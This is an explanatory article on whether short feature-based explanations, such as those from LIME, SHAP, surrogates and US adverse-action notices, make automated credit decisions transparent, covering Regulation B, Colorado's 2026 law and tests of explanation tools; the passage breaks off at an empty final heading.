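# Can an explanation that names only a few features make an automated decision transparent enough?

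## What an explanation of an automated decision can leave out

Lenders, employers and public authorities use scoring models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Such a model takes in features, which are single pieces of information about a person, such as income or the number of late payments. It combines them into a score, which the organisation compares with a cut-off. A person whose score doesn't meet the cut-off usually receives a short explanation, which may name two or three features or come from a simpler model that approximates the scoring model. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about when such a short explanation is enough. Much of the disagreement is about what the explanation omits and what the recipient wants to do with it.

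### From features to a decision

The traditional credit model is a scorecard. The lender gives an applicant points for each feature, adds them up, and refuses anyone below the pass mark. Newer models estimate the probability that an applicant will default, often from a very large set of features, and the lender refuses when that probability is too high. These models can also contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on others. For example, a high card balance might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against anyone else. The full model includes every input, weight, interaction and threshold.

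Suppose a lender requires a score of 600 and an applicant scores 590. To explain the 10-point shortfall, the lender has to compare her with someone, such as the average applicant who scored exactly 600. American law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and the official commentary suggests a similar comparison. Compared with that average applicant, she loses 4 points for using too much of her card limits, 3 for late payments, 1.5 for a short credit history, 1 for recent applications elsewhere and 0.5 for a short time in her job.

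The refusal letter names card use and late payments. Both counted against her in the model, and no other feature counted more. The letter is accurate, but it accounts for only 7 of the 10 points. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) call this a feature-highlighting explanation, one that names a few features as the ones that mattered and omits the rest. The omission is deliberate, since a full list would overwhelm the reader and could reveal a model that the lender wants to keep secret.

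### Part of the true model, or all of a different one

Suppose the lender's staff cannot read those point losses from the model, so they fit a simpler surrogate model to its past decisions, using only home ownership and late payments as inputs. Homeowners in the lender's files tend to have long credit histories and modest card balances, so the surrogate matches the real model's decision for 95% of applicants. In the surrogate, this applicant loses 6 points for renting and 4 for late payments.

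The second letter accounts for all 10 points, but it is wrong because the lender's model never used home ownership. Buying a flat would not in itself improve the applicant's chances, and any mistake she found in her file about her housing would have played no part in the refusal.

The two letters fall short in different ways, though people often call both "simplification". What the first reports about the model is true, so it is faithful, but it is incomplete because it leaves out some of what influenced the decision, which more detail would fix. The second looks complete but is unfaithful because it describes a surrogate. Adding detail about the surrogate would only tell the applicant more about a model that did not decide her case.

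Surrogates are still useful. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare them to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers at everyday scales but breaks down outside them. An expert who knows where the approximation holds can learn a lot from it, but a lay recipient who doesn't know may be misled. People still disagree about whether it is ever honest to give such a person this kind of simplification.

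### Four common methods

Because nobody can read the models directly, most software for explaining them works post hoc, using a separate procedure to produce an explanation after the decision. Four methods appear often in the research.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains a single decision by fitting a small surrogate model around it. It makes many altered copies of the person's data, runs the full model on each, gives most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. The user caps the number of features in the formula. LIME therefore has both shortfalls by design, because the formula only approximates the model and the cap leaves out the remaining features. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description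 of the model, so they aim to match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. If the model is highly non-linear even there, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

SHAP divides the model's output among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule from game theory, where the Shapley value splits the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the person's features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the prediction. When features interact, the order affects these changes, so the method averages them over every possible order. The exact shares add up to the gap between the average prediction and this person's. For a linear model with independent features, each share is the feature's weight times the difference between the person's value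 and the average. The losses of 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points are shares of this sort, with the applicant who just passed in place of the average.

Shares that add up correctly can still go to the wrong features. The software has to fill in a value for each feature that has not yet been revealed, and it can do so in two ways. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, and left body mass index out of its inputs. When they filled in the missing features without regard to the known ones, body mass index received a share of zero. When they used values typical of people with the same known features, it received a share because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size. A standard tool can therefore list a factor that the model did not use,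 like the phantom home-ownership factor.

Chen and his co-authors recommend the first version for a refused borrower, but think the second can suit a biologist looking for patterns in nature, who may want credit spread over related features. Using records from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, they reset each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the features were ranked by the first version. However, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models, even exactly calculated Shapley values give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one.

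An anchor is a rule whose conditions, when a person meets them, lead the model to give the same result almost every time (95 percent is a usual setting), however the other features vary. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) applied the method to a model of LendingClub loans. A FICO score (the standard American credit score) of 649 or less was enough on its own for the model to predict "bad loan". For one borrower, the anchor for "good loan" combined a score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Anchors make clear which cases they cover, unlike LIME's formulas, but they give no information about anyone outside the rule.

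A counterfactual explanation states a change in the person's data that would have led to a different decision. Ideally, the change is as small as possible and everything else stays the same. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and is told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. Anyone who can run the full model can check such an explanation, so it doesn't have to rely on a surrogate. But it describes only one change that would have altered the decision, and there may be dozens.

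### Faithful and merely plausible

The applicant cannot tell the true letter from the false one by reading them, because renting is a believable reason for a refusal. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's forecast of reoffending with an explanation, and who believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

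Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation does not settle the matter either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would do better at their task, though the highlights bear no relation to the model's reasoning.

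Real explanations can also look sensible to people without being the best guide to what moved the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven collections of text in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, a ranking of words by the model's own attention weights agreed with the human markings better than LIME's ranking did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for the attention ranking, so LIME's ranking was the better guide to what had moved the model.

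Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, with tests that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

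### "These features suffice" and "the outcome depends on them"

Even a faithful list of features can be read in two ways. It can mean that the named features are enough for a refusal, or that correcting them would reverse it. The applicant with 590 points received a letter naming card use and late payments. If those two features stayed the same and the other three rose to the benchmark, she would score 593 and the lender would still refuse her, so the two named features are enough for a refusal. If only the two named features rose to the benchmark, she would score 597 and the lender would refuse her again, so correcting them would not reverse the decision. An applicant who reads the letter the second way could spend a year improving both and still fall 3 points short.

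Calling a deficit sufficient for refusal is a weak claim in this example. The benchmark is exactly at the pass mark, so any one of the five deficits would be enough alone, including the half-point for her time in the job.

DeYoung and colleagues turned the two readings into tests. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score for the outcome falls when the named features are removed, and a large fall means that the outcome depended on them. This tests faithfulness, so a good result does not mean that the explanation is complete. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the named features remain, and a small fall is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

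Interactions between features are one way this happens, as in a credit example from the same paper. A short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default (the probability on a different scale), but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. Shapley shares split the joint effect equally, with 2 for each feature, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Removing those two takes away 5.5, and keeping only those two preserves 5.5. If the notice named delinquency and card use instead, removing them would take away 7 but keeping only them would preserve just 3, so it would do better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency.

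Correcting the card-use entry alone would lower the applicant's log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the first notice. If that entry was a mistake, the notice gave her no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should simply rank features by the effect of correcting each one. Where a penalty applies if either of two features is bad, correcting only one has no effect, so such a ranking would credit neither. Another option is to rank features directly by sufficiency. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) compared such a ranking with SHAP's, using data that included German credit records, and found the sufficiency ranking more informative at any given number of features.

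### What the recipient needs the explanation for

Whether any of these methods is adequate depends on the purpose of the explanation. Wachter and colleagues give three aims for the person affected: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change for next time. An explanation can also serve two other aims, finding errors in the data and oversight by a regulator. From here on, "adequate" means adequate for one of these five aims.

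Understanding a decision requires the least from an explanation. The two-factor letter gives a fair answer to an applicant who wants to know what chiefly counted against her. To find errors she needs more, because the points she lost on a feature against the benchmark are not a measure of how many points a wrong entry lost her. Her time in the job took off half a point, so the letter does not mention it. But if the file records one year and the truth is twelve, the correct figure might have earned her the missing 10 points.

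Recourse means accepting a decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better one next time. To do that, an applicant needs to know which features to change and by how much. Barocas and colleagues add that real actions rarely affect only one feature. A better-paid job, for example, raises income but resets length of employment to zero. They also see a trade-off between explanations. One that describes the smallest change needed to reverse the decision may be good advice but leave the applicant unaware of the factors that counted most against her.

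Contesting a decision means showing that it was wrong and should be reversed. The grounds may be a feature that the letter left out, such as one the lender had no right to use. A surrogate model can hide such a feature or wrongly indicate that the lender used one. A regulator has a different problem, because a pattern of discrimination across thousands of applicants may not show in any single letter. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

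## The reasons American lenders must give for refusing credit

American law requires a feature-highlighting explanation when a lender refuses consumer credit. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to make lenders state their principal reasons for refusing an applicant. The duty also covers refusals to increase existing credit and some unfavourable changes to it. Regulation B implements the act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes an official interpretation of it. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and can either give the reasons then or tell her that she has a right to ask for them.

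### What the notice must contain and what it may omit

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the interpretation on these notices, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must do so even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness, and the interpretation gives the age of her car as an example.

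So the rules require a lender to give reasons its model actually used, but not all of them. The letter that named card use and late payments would comply, although those two reasons accounted for only 7 of the 10 missing points. The letter based on the surrogate model would break the rules because it cited home ownership, which the lender's model never scored.

A lender must also state its reasons precisely. Regulation B comes with sample forms on which a lender can tick its reasons, and an appendix, which CustomsMobile reproduces, warns against ticking the closest one if none fits exactly. A lender that looks only at references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". It also isn't enough to tell the applicant that the lender used her credit report. If the lender refused her because the report showed overdue debts, it has to give those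 debts as the reason. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, makes lenders disclose up to four key factors that lowered a credit score they used (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). Listing those factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons, because they explain the score and the lender has to explain its decision.

The lender may leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that a short residence counted against them, but the direction of the effect is harder to guess for other features.

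The lender also chooses how to pick the reasons. The interpretation offers two methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. The first compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. That comparison produced the losses of 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points for the applicant who scored 590. The second compares her points with the average among all applicants. Suppose all applicants average 5 points more than she does for credit history, 4 more for card use and 2 more for late payments. A two-reason letter would then name credit history and card use, and late payments would drop out. Both letters would follow an approved method. Because the choice of comparison affects which factors count as principal, the ban on leaving out a principal reason is weaker than it looks.

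### Discouraging discrimination and informing applicants

Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes for these notices in the legislative history and the legal literature. One is to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. This purpose applies mainly to disparate treatment, where a lender treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. It depends on the stated reasons being the real ones, since otherwise a lender could refuse someone for her race and cite her late payments.

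An incomplete notice can serve this purpose as long as the forbidden ground was one of the main reasons for the refusal. If a forbidden feature lowered the applicant's score by only half a point, it would probably not count as a principal reason, and the lender could lawfully omit it from the notice. The lender would still be breaking the law by using the feature, but the applicant could not tell this from the notice.

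The other purpose is educational. The notice should show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve their position or correct mistakes. A short list serves this purpose less well. The applicant whose file recorded one year in her job instead of twelve would get a notice that complied with every rule above but didn't mention her job.

### The federal position after 2025

As lenders moved from scorecards to machine learning, the CFPB issued two circulars, in 2022 and 2023, clarifying that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. A CFPB text in the Federal Register, available through Justia (2024), repeats that the reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually used, and links the notices to fairness and equal opportunity. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in 2025 along with other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out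 that this did not change the statute or the official interpretation. Since the interpretation already covers any "credit scoring system", a lender still can't use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving reasons. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's plain statement of this rule, which may matter more to compliance departments than to courts.

A larger change followed in 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the final rule of 22 April took effect on 21 July and removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than others, even if the lender did not intend it. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and put new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on disparate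 treatment.

NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* objects that the effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977 and that Congress, the courts and earlier regulators had consistently supported it. The CFPB now maintains that the act never covered unintended effects. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency will no longer use this kind of statistical analysis to identify discriminatory lending under the act.

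This increases reliance on individual notices, but a single accurate notice can't show a pattern across thousands of applicants. Finding such a pattern takes the kind of analysis that the CFPB has given up.

### What Colorado adds

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require more than reasons. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It replaces a broader AI act from 2024 that never came into force. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. A system falls under the act only if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

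Organisations must give notice that they use such a system. If they decide against someone, they have 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's part in it. They must also explain how the person can get further information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask how to obtain their personal data and correct mistakes in it, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the system's output.

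The act does not require the lender to give a refused applicant the principal reasons. The human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but need not have the source code or the model's weights. The attorney general had to set the details by rule. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that an August draft went further and would have required the principal reasons too, and that a generic reference to "internal policies" would not have been enough. The state's Department of Law revised the draft in October and has since adopted final rules. These cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

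A lender's federal notice will satisfy the Colorado act only if it also contains what Colorado requires, so a list of two reasons is not enough. The act requires the types, categories and sources of the data, and instructions for requesting the data itself. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, overstates this requirement by writing that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan.

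Those instructions could still help the applicant with the wrong job record. Even if her letter didn't mention her job, she could ask for her file and see the mistake there. Colorado deals with this omission by giving applicants access to their data rather than requiring a longer explanation. The act helps her much less if the data are right and the model is wrong, because it doesn't require anyone to correct a score or a prediction. An organisation can also withhold trade secrets if it tells her so.

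Enforcement may be light at first. The act gives individuals no right to sue, and the attorney general's office has told businesses that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that this assurance is not binding and asks for at least twelve months before the rules apply. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also have delayed the start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave the date as 1 January in *A view from DC*.

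### How researchers at Wells Fargo pick the reasons

Both of the CFPB's example methods compare points factor by factor. This works for a scorecard, where every factor has its own points. In a model with interactions, how much high card use lowers the score depends on the rest of the applicant's file, so there is no separate number to compare. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) propose a way to calculate one in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

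Their model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses anyone above a threshold. They calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default, because contributions are usually easier to separate on that scale. The procedure has four steps.

1. The lender groups closely related features into factors. For example, three measures of overdue debt become one factor.
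2. It chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
3. It divides the difference in log-odds between the refused applicant and the reference among the factors, using a method called Baseline Shapley.
4. It names the factors with the largest shares.

Like SHAP, Baseline Shapley averages over every order in which the features can change. For a feature that has not changed yet, SHAP averages over many people's values, while Baseline Shapley uses the value of the one reference applicant.

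With two factors there are only two orders. Write f for the model's log-odds, D for the declined applicant's value and A for the approved reference's value, with the first factor listed first. The first factor's share is then

½ { [f(D, D) − f(A, D)] + [f(D, A) − f(A, A)] }

The first bracket is the effect of switching factor one when factor two has the declined applicant's value, and the second is the effect when factor two has the reference applicant's value. The two brackets are equal if the factors don't interact. With more factors, the lender has to run the model on every combination of the two applicants' values, or 32 runs for five factors and 1,024 for ten. Nair and colleagues consider this practical for up to about 20 factors.

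Some of those mixtures describe people who are almost impossible, such as someone with four overdue accounts but no money overdue. The training data included no such cases, so the model's output for them is unreliable. This is one reason to group related features and switch them together.

Grouping can also change what the applicant reads. The researchers tried the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers with ten features. One refused applicant had a predicted default risk of 85.8%. When they treated the features separately, three measures of overdue debt received 31.3%, 28.9% and 16.6% of the difference, and the age of her oldest credit account received 26.5%. A letter with room for two reasons would have named overdue debt twice, in slightly different words. After grouping, overdue debt had 75.7% and credit age 30.2%, so both would appear. (The shares of these two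 add up to more than 100% because her balances counted slightly in her favour.)

Nair and colleagues also want lenders to restrict the model itself. If an extra overdue account lowered the predicted risk, no list of reasons would make sense to the applicant. They forced the predicted risk to move in only one direction for six of the ten features, and the restricted model was no worse than an unrestricted one at ranking new customers by risk (0.797 against 0.787, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They left the other four features unrestricted, including average card balance. Its relation to risk was roughly quadratic, so it can change direction. An applicant who read only "average card balance", as the rules allow, might not know whether hers was too high or too low.

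### Which approved applicant to compare with

The choice of reference applicant can matter as much as the calculation. As an illustration, Nair and colleagues built one from the 75th percentile of each feature, which gave a predicted default risk of 1.6%. Another of their refused applicants had a predicted risk of 29.4%, just above the 25% threshold for refusal. Credit age accounted for 59.4% of the difference between her and the reference applicant, and credit inquiries for 36.2%.

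Her log-odds were 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the threshold, so about 93% of the difference that the procedure divided up was the gap between an excellent applicant and one who would barely pass. The resulting letter would mostly explain why she was not an excellent risk, even though applicants much weaker than that could get the loan she wanted. The same two factors might well rank highest against a borderline reference, but the illustration does not test that.

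Nair and colleagues do not settle on one reference point. They report that lenders commonly use a reference with values at or near the best possible, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant, which would show her the smallest changes she needs. However, that point would differ from person to person, which could be hard to explain to customers, and the lender knows the approval boundary only approximately because it estimated the model from data.

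Shanklin and colleagues treat the question as part of the broader problem of how to choose among tests of faithfulness that disagree. They rewrite eight such tests, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in a common form. Each test specifies which altered versions of the applicant to compare her with, what change in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Writing the tests this way shows that they check different claims. Some check whether the numbers attached to features predict changes in the score, some whether the score depends on the named features, and some whether those features are enough to support it.

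They argue that the meaning of "faithful" isn't enough to determine the right test. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but whether a list of features is accurate depends on what the list is taken to claim. To decide what the lender is claiming, they look at the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

They put the Wells Fargo procedure into the same form. It is equivalent to a test that replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and records how far the log-odds falls. A notice scores well if replacing more of the factors it names tends to produce a larger fall. The reasons the procedure selects always get the best possible score, so a lender can't use this test to tell whether it chose a good procedure and needs some other justification for the choice.

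Shanklin and colleagues find a basis for choosing the reference applicant. The notice explains why the lender refused this applicant instead of approving her, so she should be compared with the standard for approval. The CFPB's first example method makes that comparison. The notice's educational purpose also favours a reference close to the threshold, because the applicant needs to know where she fell short of qualifying. All three considerations count against the 75th-percentile profile, though the procedure works equally well with a better reference.

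### Factors that matter only together

Interactions between features are harder to capture in a short list of reasons. In the credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, short history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together, yet the two-reason notice names delinquency (3) and inquiries (2.5). This happens because the method averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders of switching features to the applicant's values. If history switches first, the log-odds don't change until card use switches too, so card use is credited with the full 4. In the other order, history is credited with it. Each therefore averages 2, which is less than delinquency or inquiries.

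Suppose this applicant needs to lower her log-odds by 3.5 to get the loan. Correcting her card use alone would be enough, since it removes the entire 4. But she would have to correct both of the factors in the notice, delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either of the two it omits would be enough.

By splitting the joint effect, the procedure does avoid counting the same 4 points twice, once for each factor. It would pick the right principal reasons if the rules defined them as the factors responsible for the largest shares of the difference, but they don't. A lender doesn't have to say how or how much a factor counted, so the shares don't need to add up for the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the educational purpose is a reason against using the procedure here, because the procedure can direct attention away from the change that would help most.

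Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. But when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would give neither factor any weight for it. If that penalty added 4, Baseline Shapley would give them 2 each, which is better because the applicant needs to hear about both.

A longer notice would solve the problem in the first example, which has only four factors and would fit within the CFPB's suggested limit. It would help less with a model that has dozens of factors. A lender could instead treat the interacting pair as one factor, as Nair and colleagues do with correlated features. The pair would then have a share of 4 and come first on the list. But credit history and card use are different things, and under the appendix to Regulation B, lenders should disclose separately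 any factors that they consider separately. A lender that grouped the two would probably still have to name both. The applicant would then at least know to check her card-use figure.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law and its purposes give good grounds for choosing a reference near the approval threshold but leave the treatment of interactions open, and they propose no replacement rule. A lender that uses Shapley shares should therefore explain why dividing up responsibility is the right way to rank the reasons, and how the result helps applicants improve or correct their files. The official interpretation doesn't require that explanation. It allows other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of a comparison of points, a test that is hard to apply to a model in which two factors share their points.

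## Tests of explanation tools on credit models

A lender with a complex model relies on software to find the features that lowered an applicant's score, so its notices can be no more accurate than that software. FinRegLab, an American non-profit that studies financial technology, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test such tools. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) covers products from seven companies as well as free open-source software. When the researchers updated the study in July 2023, a year after its first release, they knew of no other public, independent evaluation of these tools for consumer lending. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard philanthropic centre were among the funders.

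### How the researchers checked the named features

The data came from a national credit bureau and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The researchers built four models to predict who would default within two years. The two simple models, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted features) and a small neural network, used 44 features. The two complex models, a larger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), used 652. The complex models ranked applicants by risk more accurately, scoring 0.860 and 0.871 against 0.820 and 0.802 for the simple ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

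The researchers then took 3,000 applicants with a default risk above 10%, according to XGBoost, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to identify the four features that did most to cause each refusal. Five of the companies took part, and the researchers ran four open-source versions themselves.

Nobody knows the true four reasons for a refusal by a model with 652 features, so the researchers could not check the explanations directly. They ran two tests instead and compared every tool with four features picked at random. The first tested whether the named features were enough for a refusal. The researchers looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on those four features, and if the model approved many of them, something else must have mattered. To test whether the refusal depended on the named features, they then changed all four in the applicant's favour and recorded whether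 her predicted risk fell below 10%.

The table gives average results for four SHAP tools and three LIME tools. A good tool has a low figure for similar applicants approved and a high figure for refusals reversed.

| Features chosen by | Complex models: similar applicants approved | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: similar applicants approved | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
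|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (largest harmful shares) | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Chance | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, these SHAP tools found features that nearly always went with a refusal. LIME did little better than chance, and changing the features it named raised the predicted risk by about one percentage point on average. On the logistic regression, changing the features LIME named reversed more refusals than changing those SHAP named. The researchers suggest this is because LIME fits a linear formula, which suits a model that is close to linear.

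Small choices within a method also mattered. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their shares, regardless of direction, so they could name a feature that had helped the applicant. With one of these tools, the complex models approved 24% of the similar applicants.

Even the best tools did much better on the first test than on the second. The complex models still refused 87% of applicants after the four named features were improved. One reason is that they spread the same information over many features. A simple model might have one feature for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and improving one of them does not change the others. The first test hides this problem because people who match on one of these features tend to match on the rest. Many of the 3,000 applicants may also have been so far above the 10%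 threshold that no four changes could have helped them.

### How far the tools agreed

When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they had an average of 1.8 of their four features in common. For the logistic regression, the average was 2.4. Two LIME tools had an average of only 0.3 features in common on the complex models.

Blattner and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that much of the disagreement among the good tools disappears once related features count as the same. When they sorted the features into 14 categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency, agreement on the complex models rose from 1.8 to just 2.25 out of four. It reached 3.1 when they sorted by type of loan, but that scheme had only four categories, so the tools would often have agreed by chance. Such broad categories would also be of little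 use to an applicant, who might learn only that the problem had to do with credit cards.

The researchers also compared the lists of features that the same tool gave for different models. XGBoost and the large neural network were about equally accurate, but the better SHAP tools named the same features for both only 30% of the time. This isn't necessarily a fault in the tools, since two models can reject the same person based on different features.

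### From refusal to approval

In a second task, companies had to propose changes for each applicant, ideally no more than four, that would get them approved within a year. For the logistic regression, they proposed eight changes on average, which were enough for 80% of applicants. For XGBoost, they proposed 62, which were enough for 36%, and for the large neural network, they proposed 137, which were enough for 27%. One tool got 98% of applicants approved by XGBoost, but it needed 235 changes per person. Many proposals were also unrealistic. For the large neural network, 43% of the changes were bigger than any the researchers had seen over a year in real credit files.

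These proposals overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For about a third of applicants, a company proposed changing none of the four features it had named as causes. Two companies' proposals for the same person usually had no feature in common.

The test changed only the proposed features, whereas in real life other features would change with them, and this could distort the results in either direction. Someone who pays off a card also lowers her average balance, which would help her further, but she might take out a personal loan to do it, which could hurt her. Still, the results suggest that when a complex model refuses someone, a list of the main reasons is poor advice on how to get approved.

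### What FinRegLab advises now

Lenders have changed their practice since the study. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) came out of discussions with large banks in a working group under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. It describes how lenders now choose a version of the Shapley method to suit the model, with one for decision trees and another for neural networks. SHAP software often compares the applicant with a random sample by default, but many lenders use approved applicants instead.

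Many lenders also group near-duplicate features, as the Wells Fargo researchers did. In the framework's example, late card payments would take up all four places on the notice without grouping. Once grouped, they take the first place with a share of 0.7, followed by card use (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). FinRegLab warns that careless grouping can hide what the model is doing, and that correlation alone doesn't justify grouping two features.

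Grouping also allows a better test than the one in the 2023 study. The lender changes all the features behind one reason at once, giving them the values of a real low-risk applicant. The score should improve, and that reason should move down the list. The lender can then repeat the test for reasons left off the notice, to see whether changing their features would improve the score more. This would show, for example, whether a notice had left out card use even though correcting it would help the applicant most.

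The framework sets no pass mark for any of these tests, and FinRegLab treats some variation between good tools as normal. Because banks helped write the framework, it is better evidence of what banks consider workable than of what applicants need.

### Reasons taken from a surrogate model

Some lenders used to fit a simple regression as a stand-in for their complex model and take the reasons from that. In its framework, FinRegLab rejects outright the use of such proxy models for notices, because they can't accurately measure how much each feature mattered in the real model.

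McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, built a neural network with 30 features to predict serious late payment, and a logistic regression with the same features to stand in for it. Among people the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. For 95% of people, the two models produced different lists of reasons. In one case, the network's main reason was the number of debts that had gone to collection, while the regression's was card use, which was not among the network's top four. A consumer who responded by paying down her cards might not have improved her score from the network.

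The researchers work for Equifax, the credit bureau that developed this type of network under the name NeuroDecision, and they present its ability to supply its own reasons as its main advantage. The 95% also needs careful reading because it counts lists that gave the same reasons in a different order as mismatches, and the paper doesn't report how many of these there were. One supposedly complete mismatch has "30 Days Delinquency Occurrences" on one list and "Number of Accounts 30 Days Delinquent" on the other, which most readers would consider nearly the same.

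The regression was also a weak surrogate. Two of its features were not statistically significant, and another counted in the wrong direction. A better surrogate would probably have matched more often, so the 95% figure doesn't show how often surrogates are misleading in general. But even a close surrogate can give reasons that the real model did not use, so the case against using surrogates for notices doesn't depend on that figure.

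### When lender and applicant have opposed interests

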